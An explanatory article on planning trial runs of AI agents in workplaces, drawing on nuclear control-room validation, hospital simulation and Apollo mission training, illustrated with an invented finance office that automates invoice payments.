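# Trial runs of AI agents in working organisations before full deployment

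## What a trial run is and what it tests

A trial run of an AI agent is a planned exercise in which an organisation tries out the agent with the people, procedures and computer systems it would work with, to decide whether and how to deploy it. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools and acting on other systems. For example, it might open an invoice, look up the matching order, compare the two and prepare a payment. Trial runs borrow a good deal from the way hospitals and navies rehearsed their own work long before AI agents existed.

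Testing the agent alone is not enough, as an invented example shows. A finance office uses an agent to match each supplier invoice to its purchase order. One supplier bills for 120 chairs where the office ordered 100. The agent correctly detects the difference, holds the payment and sends an approval request to the manager who placed the order. A test that scored only the agent's answer would pass it. But the manager is on leave for two weeks and nobody covers her inbox. The supplier's reminders go to the same inbox, and eventually the supplier stops delivering.

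TechTarget's trade article *The AI pilot passed the test, but the workflow failed* describes the same pattern. It reports that many companies try out agents in conditions cleaner and narrower than the real process, then run into unclear ownership, weak handoffs and unplanned exceptions once the agent goes live. The article gives no counts and names no company where this happened, so it is a practitioner's warning and offers little evidence of how common the problem is.

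### The joint system

A workflow is the series of steps, handoffs and decisions an organisation uses to do a recurring piece of work. When an agent takes over some of the steps, people keep the others, and the result depends on both. The joint system is the agent together with the people, procedures and interfaces around it, judged as one unit. The idea comes from cognitive systems engineering, which studies how people and machines handle complex work in aviation, industrial control and healthcare. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* describes the "joint cognitive system" of human and machine as the field's basic unit of analysis.

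In the invented finance office, the joint system includes the clerks, the managers who approve payments, the rule on who may approve what, the screen that shows requests, and the payment software. In the case of the chairs, the agent did its part, but the joint system failed because no rule sent the request to a deputy.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that organisations are currently automating single components in isolation. It gives the example of a bank that hands loan approval to an agent. The change can create security, compliance or functional problems in the rest of the bank's processes.

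Problems are likely to arise where the parts connect. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, argues that agents lose context at handoffs and treat compressed summaries as authoritative. Liu recommends designing these connections deliberately by specifying which outputs may enter human work, what evidence must accompany them and where a person must still decide. The evidence comes from simulated tasks and recorded runs of language-model agents, so each office has to find out for itself whether the same losses occur there.

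### How a trial run differs from other tests

A benchmark gives an agent a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, explain why the score is not enough to decide whether to deploy it. If an agent is right on 80% of cases, the decision depends on whether anyone can identify the wrong 20% and send them to a person, and on how much that review costs. In their study, agents with almost the same accuracy needed quite different amounts of human review.

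Chatrath and colleagues' method comes close to evaluating the joint system, but it does not always involve a trial run. If a person reviews only finished work, the evaluator can replay saved runs of the agent and calculate what would have happened under different review rules. For this calculation, the evaluator supplies a model of how the reviewer performs. If a person steps in during a task, replay no longer works, because the intervention changes what the agent does next. They say that the evaluator must then execute or simulate the whole arrangement.

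A trial run puts an actual person in that position. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, a survey of decision-support tools in medicine, also distinguishes evaluations that can predict success in a real clinic by whether they ask people to respond to the tool. By this standard, a shadow run, in which nobody sees the agent's output, only partly tests the joint system, however realistic its cases are.

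The developer of an AI model also evaluates it before release, to learn what it can do and how it might cause harm across many possible uses. That work is necessary, but the developer does not know the details of a particular finance office, such as who covers for whom during the summer or which approval rule nobody has updated in five years. A model can therefore pass all the developer's tests and still encounter situations in that office that the tests did not cover.

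Agents also make ordinary software testing harder. Huo and colleagues point out that an agent can produce different outputs from the same input, so one successful run is weak evidence that it will succeed again. An early misunderstanding can spread through dozens of later steps before anyone notices, and many failures show up only in the trajectory, the recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations. A full end-to-end test needs realistic inputs and an environment close to the live one, and usually only the deploying organisation has both.

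### The forms of trial

Trials differ in their exposure, meaning how much real work the agent can affect. A cautious organisation starts with little exposure and increases it as the evidence allows.

A tabletop walk-through is the least realistic kind of trial run. The people who do the work talk through several cases together from beginning to end, without running the agent. TechTarget's suggested planning questions would make a reasonable agenda: who owns the agent's output, which steps need approval, and which exceptions go to a person. Somebody in the invented office might well have asked what happens when the approver is away. The weakness is that participants can only describe the work as they believe it happens.

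A rehearsal is a trial run on staged cases, with real staff in their usual roles and no real consequences. The finance office could feed made-up invoices into a copy of its payment system and let clerks and managers deal with them at their own desks. Hospitals do something similar with manikins in working wards. *Bridging the Gap between Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done* (Deutsch, 2017) lists uses ranging from a simple handover between staff to a disaster drill, including preparing for a new module of an electronic record system.

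In a shadow run, the agent processes real cases and the organisation records its output without acting on it. Medical researchers also call this a "silent trial" or "silent evaluation", as McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial intelligence in context*. For business agents, *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) calls the shadow run the most important discipline in a first deployment. It says shadow runs reveal missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless escalations, invented facts, hostile instructions hidden in the input, and corrections that employees make unnoticed.

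A shadow run is safe because it has no effect on the work, but this is also its main limit. In a British evaluation of chest X-ray software, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists and clinicians could not see the AI's output. This protected patients from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence at hand contradicts it, but it also prevented the evaluation from measuring that bias. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent use can show how fast and how accurately software handles incoming cases, but cannot directly establish that it reduces pathologists' work. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* says that a study has to show clinicians the output to learn whether they change what they do.

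Many shadow runs reveal less than they could. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies published between 2015 and 2025, most of which reported technical measures of accuracy. Far fewer checked the output against what clinicians established on the spot, and relatively little was reported about how people and software interact. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that such trials lack clear guidelines and vary hugely in how they are run.

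In a supervised live run, the agent's output takes effect after a person approves it. The finance office now pays real suppliers on the agent's recommendation, so a careless approval costs money. This is the first form of trial in which the office can see how approvers behave with a full queue and a deadline.

A staged rollout widens the agent's users, cases or authority step by step, with a decision before each step. The office might begin with one department's invoices under £500 and add departments later. The rollout can stop at any step. *The Integrator Advantage* describes a report on invoice exceptions as suitable for a pilot but lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid.

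For the invented finance office, the differences look like this:

| Form of trial | Software | People | Procedures | Interfaces | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop walk-through | Missing access rights, if somebody thinks to ask | Disagreement over who owns a result | Steps without an owner, such as approval during leave | Messages with no agreed recipient | What the agent and the staff actually do |
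| Rehearsal | Errors on staged invoices; responses to a deliberately broken connection | Whether clerks notice a planted mistake | Instructions that nobody can follow in the time allowed | Screens that hide the evidence an approver needs | Faults in cases nobody thought to stage; habits that form over months |
| Shadow run | Errors on real invoices; slow or failing connections | Corrections that clerks make without recording them | Real exceptions that the written procedure omits | Data that arrives late or in the wrong format | How staff respond to the output; whether they save time |
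| Supervised live run | Errors in writing to the live payment system | Approval without reading; overloaded approvers | Queues behind absent managers | Requests that approvers miss or misread | How the agent performs without approval; mistakes that approvers miss, unless somebody checks again |
| Staged rollout | Failures at higher volume and on rarer invoices | Attention and skill that fade with time | Customs that differ between departments | Conflicts with systems that the earlier stages did not touch | Faults whose trigger has not yet occurred |

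### Latent faults

The gap in the approval rule existed before the office bought the agent. It was a latent fault, which is a weakness in equipment, procedure, staffing or teamwork that does no harm until circumstances expose it. Hospitals call this a "latent safety threat".

James Reason, the psychologist who made the idea well known, separates active failures from latent failures in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990). Active failures are mistakes by people such as pilots or control room operators that have an immediate effect, while latent failures are introduced by designers and managers and may lie dormant for years. He supports the distinction with an industry analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants, reported in 1983 and 1984. The analysts found 387 root causes, of which operators initiated only about 8%. Deficient procedures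 or documentation accounted for 43% of the human performance problems, or more than a fifth of all causes. These figures are old and come from one industry, so the percentages are unlikely to be the same in a finance office. But they suggest that an investigation that stops at the last person to handle the case will miss most of what went wrong.

Trial runs are useful because an organisation can find some of its weaknesses without predicting exactly what will go wrong. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, writes that the specific form of an active failure is often hard to predict, but that an organisation can find and repair latent conditions before they contribute to an accident. In a trial run, the finance office can discover that no manager has a deputy, even though it cannot know which manager will be away when a disputed invoice arrives.

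In the earlier paper, Reason compares latent failures to germs already present in a body, but he admits that the metaphor is far from a workable theory and would have little value if people could identify such failures only after an accident. He also observes that layers of protection make a system harder for its operators to understand. This matters for AI agents because the usual response to doubts about an agent is to add another approval step. Each added step is a new procedure in which requests can wait in a queue or the approver can be absent, so it needs a trial like any other part of the system.

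### Work as written down and work as done

Before the invented office had an agent, a clerk would have known that the manager was on leave and gone to a colleague instead. No procedure mentions this. Safety researchers distinguish between work as imagined, which is what designers, managers and regulators believe happens or should happen, and work as done, which is what people actually do. Deutsch takes the distinction from Erik Hollnagel and adds that healthcare staff often work around an obstacle without reporting it, let alone removing it. The written procedure then looks sound because people quietly make up for its defects. An organisation that configures an agent from the written procedure leaves out these workarounds.

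Old records show work only as somebody documented it, which depends on that person's memory, the time available and the purpose of the form. People may also behave differently when they know that someone is observing them. Deutsch suggests that simulation followed by a skilled discussion may come closest to work as done, particularly for uncommon events. This is her opinion, given in an editorial that does not test it, and she is a doctor who has herself published on simulation. Her other point is better supported, as she cites a large review which found that different methods of detecting safety problems in hospitals overlap very little in the problems they find. If the same holds for trials of agents, a rehearsal is still worth doing after a successful shadow run because it may find different problems.

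### High-reliability organisations

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that had few serious accidents despite doing dangerous work. The sociologist Charles Perrow had recently argued that accidents are normal in complex, tightly connected systems, and the Berkeley group wanted to know how some organisations had avoided them. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, names the original sites as US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant. The group came to use "high-reliability organisation" for one that must both perform at a high level and avoid catastrophe, and cannot easily trade one for the other. Such an organisation hesitates to learn by trial and error "for fear that the first error will be the last trial". Rehearsal lets its staff make mistakes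 they can survive. Roberts, one of the founders of the field, concedes that authors still disagree on the definition, that most studies begin by picking organisations already thought to be reliable, and that the label has become a marketing device.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how an aircraft carrier's crew prepares for deployment. The crew spends many weeks handling individual aircraft, then many more handling gradually increasing numbers. Manuals cover the separate tasks but rarely explain how to combine them, so the crew learns this on the ship. On one carrier, the Navy cut the preparation by two weeks to save money, and the crew had to finish its training during a demanding exercise at sea. It succeeded, but the researchers judged that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. This observation comes from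 a single ship, without a measured accident rate. A finance office is in an easier position than a carrier because it can survive a wrong payment and often get the money back. It can therefore learn some things from live work, provided that it keeps the amounts small and checks quickly. It needs rehearsals most for the mistakes that it could not reverse.

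## Setting the question, the baseline and the pass marks

If an organisation starts a trial without deciding what would count as failure, it can present almost any result as a success. It has to set the question, the baseline and the pass marks before anyone sees how the agent performs.

In the invented finance office, six clerks deal with 1,000 supplier invoices a week and handle 95% of them correctly. They handle an invoice correctly when the right supplier receives the right amount on time, with the approvals the office's rules require, or when they rightly refuse to pay. Most of the other 50 invoices are paid late or charged to the wrong budget, but about once a week the office makes a severe error by paying the wrong bank account or paying the same invoice twice.

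### Preparing the trial

The office begins by naming the decision that the trial must inform, which is whether the agent should prepare the payments for all 1,000 invoices, with a clerk approving each one. An aim such as "seeing how the agent does" would be too vague, because no result would tell the office what to do next. Since clerks will approve every payment, the trial has to include their approvals, but it does not have to show that the agent can safely pay suppliers on its own.

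The office must also be able to act on what it learns. In the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), Pedro Trueba Alonso of Tecnatom, a Spanish nuclear engineering company, argues that validating a control room could be meaningless if nobody corrects the faults found. He adds that faults that emerge at the very end of a project are expensive and slow to correct. The finance office should therefore hold its trial before it moves two of the clerks to other jobs.

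Next, somebody has to watch how the clerks actually do the work, including at the end of a month, when an invoice is disputed, and when a clerk hands over work before a holiday. In *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2012) similarly advise nuclear plants that a digital replacement should take account of how staff actually used the old system, including uses its designers never intended. In the invented office, the clerks might type warnings about a supplier into a field meant for delivery notes, and an agent that ignored the field would miss them.

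The observer's notes help the office to list suspected failures under four headings: agent, person, procedure and interface. Without the headings, people tend to think only of the agent's mistakes. Failures under different headings also need different repairs. If a clerk approves a payment to the wrong account because she was in a hurry, the office may need to reduce her workload, but if the approval screen does not show the account number, the office needs to change the screen. The trial should include at least one case or observation for each suspected failure.

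The office then measures its present process to get a baseline. It should have somebody check a random sample of past invoices against the orders, delivery records and bank statements. This is better than relying on complaints from suppliers, because few suppliers complain about being paid twice. The same person should check the trial's invoices in the same way. Otherwise the agent may look worse than the clerks merely because somebody looked harder for its mistakes. The office should also record how long the work takes, since an agent that saves no time may not be worth having.

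Finally, the office writes down its pass marks, its stopping conditions and the name of the person who can stop the trial. A pass mark is a result, set before the trial, that the office must reach for the agent to advance. A stopping condition is an event that halts the trial, such as a payment sent without approval. The person who can stop the trial needs a deputy and preferably should not be the manager who bought the agent. Written pass marks are harder to lower quietly once people are impatient to launch.

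### Integrated system validation

The nuclear industry has a well-developed method for this kind of test, called integrated system validation. It measures whether a plant's hardware, software, procedures and staff together support safe operation. The main guidance is NUREG-0711, a review model by O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use it to judge the work of companies that apply to build or change a plant.

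O'Hara and Wachtel's *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems* explains why the industry needed such a test. Engineers used to consider a complex system validated once they had shown that its components were reliable, which left out how hardware, software and staff interact.

Under the NRC's guidance, a company first checks, without running the design, whether the displays and controls support staff's tasks and follow accepted design guidelines. After correcting the significant faults, it runs a small pilot of the test with people who will not take part in the full test. Operating crews then work through realistic scenarios in a simulator while evaluators measure their performance against criteria. A result that misses its criterion becomes a "human engineering discrepancy", a fault that the company must analyse and may have to correct.

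The NRC expects this kind of review for changes that alter what staff do or how demanding the work is, or that affect screens and procedures in ways that could make performance worse. An agent that prepares payments would probably do all three. Trueba Alonso adds that some plants validate only changes to safety systems, and that this is too narrow because other changes can also disrupt the operators' work.

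A finance office should copy only some of the nuclear industry's practice. Boring and Lau (2015), in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, criticise the industry for concentrating on a final test and neglecting evaluation earlier in the design. They add that NUREG-0711 mainly helps the regulator check a company's work, so it gives the company less practical guidance. The office needs the reasoning that connects a test to real work, but it can do without a replica control room.

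### Four kinds of validity

*Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out that reasoning. Evaluators observe a crew in a simulator and infer how the real plant will perform. A serious weakness in any of four kinds of validity undermines that inference.

System representation validity is the degree to which the test includes the parts of the real system that matter. An agent trial needs the same version of the agent, tools, permissions and screens that the clerks will use later. The NRC also wants information to reach operators with the same delay as in the plant. If the real payment system takes ten minutes to show a new order, the trial copy should too.

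The people must also be representative. The NRC tells companies to avoid participants who belong to the design organisation, took part in earlier evaluations or are known as good performers. A finance office with six clerks cannot follow this completely, but it can include the newest clerk as well as the enthusiast who helped to choose the agent. It should also test with the fewest staff it would ever have at work.

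O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues warn against filling a test with scenarios that are familiar, easy to run or certain to end well. They recommend adding tiredness, sudden changes in workload and situations designed to provoke mistakes. The office could give the agent 200 invoices in one morning after a quiet week, including one from a supplier whose name differs from another's by one letter. It should also repeat part of the trial if the agent's developer replaces the underlying model, because the old results came from a system the office no longer uses.

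Performance representation validity concerns whether the evaluators measure what matters. Measuring only the final result is risky because, as O'Hara and Wachtel observe, skilled operators can often compensate for a bad design by taking on a high workload. The invented office might still handle 95% of invoices correctly because two clerks stay until eight every evening to fix the agent's mistakes. Evaluators who measured only that percentage would see no problem until one of the clerks resigned.

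Nuclear evaluators therefore also measure how people carry out their tasks, how hard they have to work, and their situation awareness, which is how well their understanding of the plant matches its actual condition. In the finance office, an observer could ask a clerk which payments the agent has already prepared and which are waiting for a manager. The question may prompt the clerk to look at something she would otherwise have ignored, so it is safer to ask at the end of a batch, when it can no longer affect her work on that batch.

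Test design validity concerns how evaluators run a test, which can go wrong even when the test includes the right people and measures. Someone from the agent's supplier standing beside a clerk may give hints without meaning to, and the clerk may give the answers she thinks the evaluators want. The NRC asks for evaluators who had no part in the design, standard instructions for participants, and a varied order of scenarios so that the easy ones do not always come first.

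It also recommends that participants practise until their performance stops improving, but not on the test scenarios themselves. With only a few crews, evaluators should deliberately give each one a similar range of scenarios, because random assignment evens out differences only with large numbers. With six clerks, the office would do well to share out the difficult invoices evenly by hand.

Statistical conclusion validity is about whether the results justify the verdict. O'Hara and Wachtel start from the assumption that performance is unacceptable, so the burden of proof is on those who want to show otherwise. The finance office therefore needs more than a lack of evidence that the agent causes harm. A score of 95% in the trial also doesn't prove that the office will achieve 95% afterwards, because chance affects the score by an amount that depends on the number of invoices.

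O'Hara and Wachtel concede that strict statistical analysis is often impractical. A validation covers many different conditions, so evaluators may have few results for any one of them, and good crews sometimes reach the same outcome in different ways. The two authors accept instead a documented judgement of whether the margin between the observed results and the criterion is large enough. The NRC likewise asks companies to allow for performance that varies more in real operation than in the test, and to record the test's limitations, such as the absence of conflict between productivity and safety. Most office rehearsals would have the same limitation, because no real supplier is pressing for payment.

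The NRC also requires companies to say whether each measure is pass/fail or diagnostic. Pass/fail measures determine whether the company may accept the design, while diagnostic measures help explain why people performed as they did. For the finance office, the share of invoices handled correctly is a pass/fail measure. The time clerks spend on each approval is diagnostic, because four seconds could mean they are not reading or the screen is very clear. If the office does not label its measures in advance, it may be tempted to excuse a missed pass mark by pointing to a good diagnostic result.

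### A validation in a control room

*Lessons Learned from Performing a Human Factors Engineering Validation* (Braarud, Svengren and colleagues, 2018) describes a test at an American nuclear plant that was replacing its analogue main turbine controls with a digital system. The plant did not classify these controls as a safety system, so it did not need a full validation and used a scaled-down version of NUREG-0711. Two specialists from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, neither of whom had worked on the design, led the test and made the final decisions. A support team of seven supplied knowledge of the plant, the simulator and the new system. Braarud and colleagues admit that complete independence is hard to achieve, because the designers often know best which problems to test for.

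Only one crew of four took part, made up of two supervisors and two reactor operators, although one passage in the report lists five roles. The crew worked through 11 scenarios in the plant's training simulator over about two days. A full start-up can take hours, so the evaluators used shorter scenarios about the tasks the new system would change most. They also divided the crew into two teams and repeated two scenarios to see some of the variation between users.

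Observers rated the crew's performance on a scale from 1 to 6. After each scenario, the operators rated their own workload and situation awareness and discussed the scenario in an interview. A score of 2 or lower on a high-priority item counted as a potential fault, as did an operator's rating in the worst quarter of the scale. The evaluators sorted the faults by priority. Priority 1 faults had consequences for safety or for keeping the plant running, and the plant would have to correct them. Priority 2 faults could affect the plant's or the operators' performance.

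The evaluators found no priority 1 faults and concluded that the system was acceptable if the plant dealt satisfactorily with the priority 2 faults. Their list of priority 2 faults has 30 entries, including a few repetitions. Eighteen concern procedures or the operators' familiarity with the system, seven concern the interface and five concern the simulator. For example, operators could too easily give a command by accidentally double-clicking the trackpad. The procedures referred to screens by number, while the system showed them by name. The operators also skipped one step because they could not find a status light.

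This test is fairly weak evidence that the system was acceptable. It used only one crew, so it could not measure how much crews differ. The operators improved noticeably over the two days, so they had probably not reached the stable performance that the NRC expects before a test begins. The simulator could not yet reproduce some malfunctions, so the evaluators relied mainly on interviews and observation, for which they had no predefined thresholds. But the test was good at finding faults. More than half of the faults listed were in procedures and training, and a test of the software alone would probably have missed them.

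The priorities also depended on judgement. The evaluators put an inactive button for closing all the valves in priority 2, even though they considered it particularly important and thought it should always be available. A finance office could have the same difficulty deciding what counts as "severe", so it should agree on several examples before the trial begins.

### A one-page plan for the invented office

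The invented office's plan fits on one page:

| Item | What the office writes down |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the agent should prepare payments for all 1,000 invoices a week, with a clerk approving each one |
| Present process | Six clerks; 95% of invoices correct; about one severe error per 1,000 invoices |
| Suspected failures | Agent: treats a credit note as an invoice. Person: approves without opening the order. Procedure: provides no deputy for an absent manager. Interface: hides the supplier's bank account from the approver |
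| Trials | A rehearsal on staged invoices; a shadow run on real ones; a supervised live run on a mixed share of each week's invoices |
| Participants | All six clerks and the managers who approve payments, including one week with only four clerks at work |
| Condition for starting live work | The office has corrected every known fault that could cause a severe error |
| Pass mark | At least 95% of invoices in the supervised live run are correct after the clerk's decision |
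| Limit for severe errors | No more than one per 1,000 invoices, whatever the overall percentage |
| Diagnostic measures | Time per approval; how often clerks open the order; overtime; clerks' ratings of their workload; age of waiting requests |
| Stopping conditions | A payment leaves without approval; the agent changes a supplier's bank details; two severe errors occur in one week; more than 100 invoices wait longer than two days |
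| Who can stop the trial | The accounts supervisor, or her named deputy; any clerk can pause the agent and call them |
| Who judges the result | An internal auditor who had no part in choosing or configuring the agent |
| Known limitations | The trial does not cover the end of the financial year, and staff know that somebody is observing them |

The 95% mark applies to the agent and the clerks together. The office can pass if the agent prepares only 90% of payments correctly but the clerks repair enough of the rest, and it can fail if the agent gets 96% right but the clerks wrongly reject many good payments. Only the supervised live run can test this mark fairly, because no clerk reviews the agent's output in the shadow run, and the office will have chosen many of the rehearsal's invoices for their difficulty. A score of 85% in the rehearsal might therefore be respectable.

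The separate limit on severe errors is necessary because a percentage counts all mistakes equally. Suppose the agent cuts mistakes from 50 a week to 30, but severe errors (money sent to the wrong place or paid twice) rise from one a week to five. The share of correct invoices would still rise to 97%. The limit of one per 1,000 is hard to check, though, because a single week with no severe errors could easily be luck.

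### Is matching the present process enough?

The NRC lists four possible bases for a criterion. A requirement comes from analysing what the system has to achieve, a benchmark from an existing system that people already accept, and a norm from the results of many earlier systems. The fourth basis is expert judgement. The finance office's 95% is a benchmark. Its main advantage is that the office already accepts that rate, so nobody has to calculate how many late payments a business can tolerate.

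Braarud and colleagues considered a benchmark for their turbine controls but instead based their criteria on what the operators needed to achieve. They accept that a benchmark helps when a requirement is hard to specify, as with mental workload. But the old and new tasks may not be comparable, because testing valves by hand is different work from watching a system test them automatically. It is also hard to say how large a difference must be before it matters in practice. For large changes that affect safety, they suggest combining both approaches.

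The comparison is also difficult in the finance office. Six clerks make different mistakes at different times, and a colleague often notices. An agent may misread one supplier's new invoice format and repeat the mistake on 40 invoices in a morning. Both processes could be right 95% of the time over a year, but the agent would occasionally make many errors in a single day. This is one reason to set stopping conditions as well as measure average accuracy.

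Some standards are requirements and should not depend on past performance. If the rules say that every payment needs approval, the office cannot excuse unapproved payments by the agent because clerks used to make a few. For workload, the office will probably have to rely on the clerks' judgement and a comparison with their present hours. O'Hara and Wachtel expect a validation to combine several bases for its standards in this way, because it measures different kinds of performance.

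Boring and Lau note that NUREG-0711, a nuclear engineering guideline, gives companies flexibility but no conclusive acceptance criteria. For the finance office, matching the quality of the present process seems a reasonable minimum if the agent also saves time or money. If it saves neither, the office has no reason to change for equal quality.

The baseline can also change during the preparations. Suppose the office notices the missing deputies while observing the work, appoints some, and finds that the clerks now handle 96% of invoices correctly without any agent. It should raise the pass mark to 96% before the trial starts. Otherwise an agent that made the work slightly worse could still pass, because the new deputies had already raised accuracy above the old pass mark.

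## Rehearsing with staff before the agent does real work

The first trial in the invented finance office's plan is a rehearsal on staged invoices. Hospitals call this kind of exercise in situ simulation and hold it where staff treat patients, using the equipment already there and whoever is on duty.

### How hospitals rehearse

*Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* (Bentley, Meshel and colleagues, 2022) describes 74 rehearsals over two years at a city hospital in New York. The organisers told staff by email that simulated cardiac arrests would take place, but not when or where. Staff responded as they would to a real patient and found a manikin. They had to fetch the defibrillator and other equipment from wherever the ward kept them. The surprise mattered because people who expect an exercise tend to prepare for it, and already know where to go.

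The organisers wrote the scenarios with each department and tried them out beforehand. They agreed "no-go" criteria with the heads of each unit for cancelling, postponing or moving a rehearsal so that it did not interfere with real care. At least three facilitators ran each rehearsal. Most scenarios lasted 5 to 15 minutes. In a debriefing of 10 to 30 minutes afterwards, participants discussed what had gone well or badly and why, while one facilitator took notes. The organisers told everyone that they were studying the system and the team, not individual performance.

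The rehearsals exposed 106 distinct latent faults. Of these, 41 concerned resources and organisation, 36 technical skill, 21 equipment and 8 medication. The most frequent problems were difficulty with the defibrillator (29 times) and failure to assign roles (27 times). Some faults would have been hard to find by reviewing documents. One trolley had no breathing tubes, although somebody had signed a list saying they were there. Some bedside buttons labelled "Code Blue", the usual term for a cardiac arrest, called the nursing station instead of the cardiac arrest team.

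Rehearsals can also find faults without surprising anyone. *Detecting latent safety threats in an interprofessional training* (Couto, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) describes a Brazilian emergency department that considered weekly surprise exercises. The organisers scheduled them for quiet hours instead, because moving the manikins was difficult and they worried that staff would object. They planned 58 exercises and cancelled nine under rules set in advance, for example when a patient was in the emergency bay or fewer than three staff were free. The other 49 exposed 56 faults. Two facilitators filled in a checklist for each scenario and compared notes. The debriefings lasted only ten minutes, which Couto and colleagues think may have been too short to discuss some of the faults properly.

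### Rehearsing before a change

A hospital about to move into a new building is in a similar position to an office about to introduce an agent. Much of the work will change at once, and nobody has done it the new way before.

*Interprofessional Collaboration in Building In Situ Simulations to Identify Threats* (Moussa, Larone Juneau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Montreal hospital prepared to move its newborn intensive care unit into single rooms. Before the builders had finished, 20 staff, including managers, a clerk and cleaners, tried out life-size mock-ups of the rooms. The same group then used the architects' plans in a tabletop exercise to work out how they would do their jobs in the new unit. Later, the organisers stocked a fifth of the unit with real equipment and held six sessions there.

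Each four-hour session included an hour to get to know the unit, two half-hour simulations and an hour's debriefing. Nine scenarios ran at the same time, so several teams could need the same person at once. In all, 108 staff took part, along with 24 parents of former patients, who played parents phoning for news or holding their babies. The sessions revealed 89 faults, about half of them in how staff communicated or called for help. For example, the intercom messages requesting a nurse and a respiratory therapist were so alike that staff could not tell which was needed.

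The organisers held the sessions ten, six and four weeks before the move. They sent each fault to the committee responsible, asked for a fix within two to four weeks, and tested the fixes in the later sessions. The hospital had resolved 68 of the faults (76%) by the time it moved. The other 21 were still open, so an organisation should decide beforehand which kinds of fault would delay its own launch.

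A drill can also combine two failures that people usually plan for separately. In *Commissioning simulations to test new healthcare facilities*, Kaba and Barnes (2019) describe a simulated fire and power cut at a new hospital in Calgary. The labour ward was on the seventh floor and the operating theatres were on the third. The plans for fires and emergency caesareans each made sense alone, but the fire alarm automatically sent the lifts to the main floor, so staff could not use them to take a woman in labour to surgery. The hospital bought sleds for carrying patients down the stairs and put a set of surgical equipment on the seventh floor.

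Another drill in Calgary involved an ambulance crew from outside the hospital. The crew went to the emergency department's entrance, which had not opened yet, and could not find the front door. A rehearsal with hospital staff alone would probably have missed this, because they already knew the way in.

### What the numbers mean

These studies count the faults that rehearsals found but do not measure how much harm the rehearsals prevented. Couto and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure effects on patients or formally track whether anyone corrected the faults. Bentley and colleagues report that the New York hospital acted on all 106 of its faults, but it often responded to gaps in skill with more teaching, which may not have worked.

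The best evidence that a rehearsal helped a patient is one story from New York. During a rehearsal, a doctor who needed to put a needle into an adult's bone found only child-sized needles in the kit. The facilitators had the kit restocked, and later that day staff on the same unit used the kit during a real cardiac arrest. A single case does not show how often rehearsals help patients.

In Montreal, staff rated the unit's readiness at 1.3 out of 5 before the simulations and 3.5 afterwards. But the number who answered the survey fell from 93 to 48, and Moussa and colleagues accept that this may have made the results look better than they were.

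The number of faults also depends on how people count them. Bentley and colleagues reduced hundreds of observations to 106 by merging duplicates, and a stricter or looser rule for merging would have given a different total. The finance office should therefore not use the number of faults to decide whether the agent passes. A rehearsal with no reported faults may have been too easy, and staff who expect blame for each fault will report fewer.

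### The alarm before Apollo 11

In 1969, controllers in Houston practised the first Moon landing in a simulator. Gene Kranz, the flight director, described one of the last exercises to NASA interviewers thirty years later. The training team, led by Dick Koos, made the simulated lander's computer give alarms that the controllers had never seen in training. Steve Bales, the guidance controller, decided that they had to abandon the landing, and they did.

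The controllers went into the debriefing believing they had done everything right. Koos told them they should have checked whether the guidance, navigation and thrusters were still working, and carried on if they were. They disagreed, but Kranz ordered Bales to write rules for the alarms. Bales phoned late that night to say Koos was right. The next day, the team practised with many combinations of alarms.

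During the real landing, the computer gave a similar alarm, 1202. Garman, an engineer supporting Bales, looked it up on a handwritten list he had made after the failed exercise (Pearlman, 2016, *Jack Garman, NASA Engineer Who 'Saved' Apollo 11 from Alarms*). The alarm meant the computer had too much to do, but the landing could continue if the alarm did not recur too often. Bales gave the go-ahead.

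*Koos control*, an article in the Australian university publication Monash Lens, dates the exercise to 5 July, 15 days before the landing, whereas Garman remembered it as a few months before. According to the article, the astronauts would almost certainly have turned back without the exercise. Garman said only that they might well have done so if Bales had called for it. Nobody can know, but the accounts agree that the exercise led the controllers to write down what each alarm required.

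Without Koos's objection at the debriefing, the controllers would have recorded the exercise as a success and gone into the landing without the rules. They needed someone there who understood the system, had no reason to defend their decision and was willing to annoy them.

Koos also had a good way of choosing scenarios. He sat in on planning meetings, noted where people failed to agree or settled a question only because it was late and they were frustrated, and built exercises around those points. The rules were also open to revision. The preface to NASA's *Apollo Flight Mission Rules* (1969), dated three months before the landing, said that the simulations would test the rules extensively and that revisions would appear on coloured pages.

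An office should be more careful about copying the pressure of this training. Kranz recalled that after weeks of repeated failure and brutal debriefings, the astronauts and controllers no longer wanted to train together. Clerks who already suspect an agent will take their jobs might give up sooner.

### A procedure for agents

An office can begin with an hour-long tabletop exercise in which the clerks, a manager and a computer technician look for obvious gaps and fix them. Whoever writes the scenarios should attend and note any unresolved arguments, as Koos did.

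Each scenario needs a page of instructions that states the suspected fault, the event that starts the rehearsal, what each outsider will say, when the rehearsal ends, and whether the agent will actually run. The agent should run if the office wants to learn about its behaviour. If the scenario depends on a particular mistake, the facilitator should plant it, because the agent may not make that mistake during the rehearsal.

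The office then sets up a copy of its payment system with no connection to the bank. Participants use their normal screens and permissions, since a special training account could hide a missing access right. The telephone numbers and email addresses also need to be fake, because a clerk who suspects fraud may call the bank and cause a real supplier's account to be frozen.

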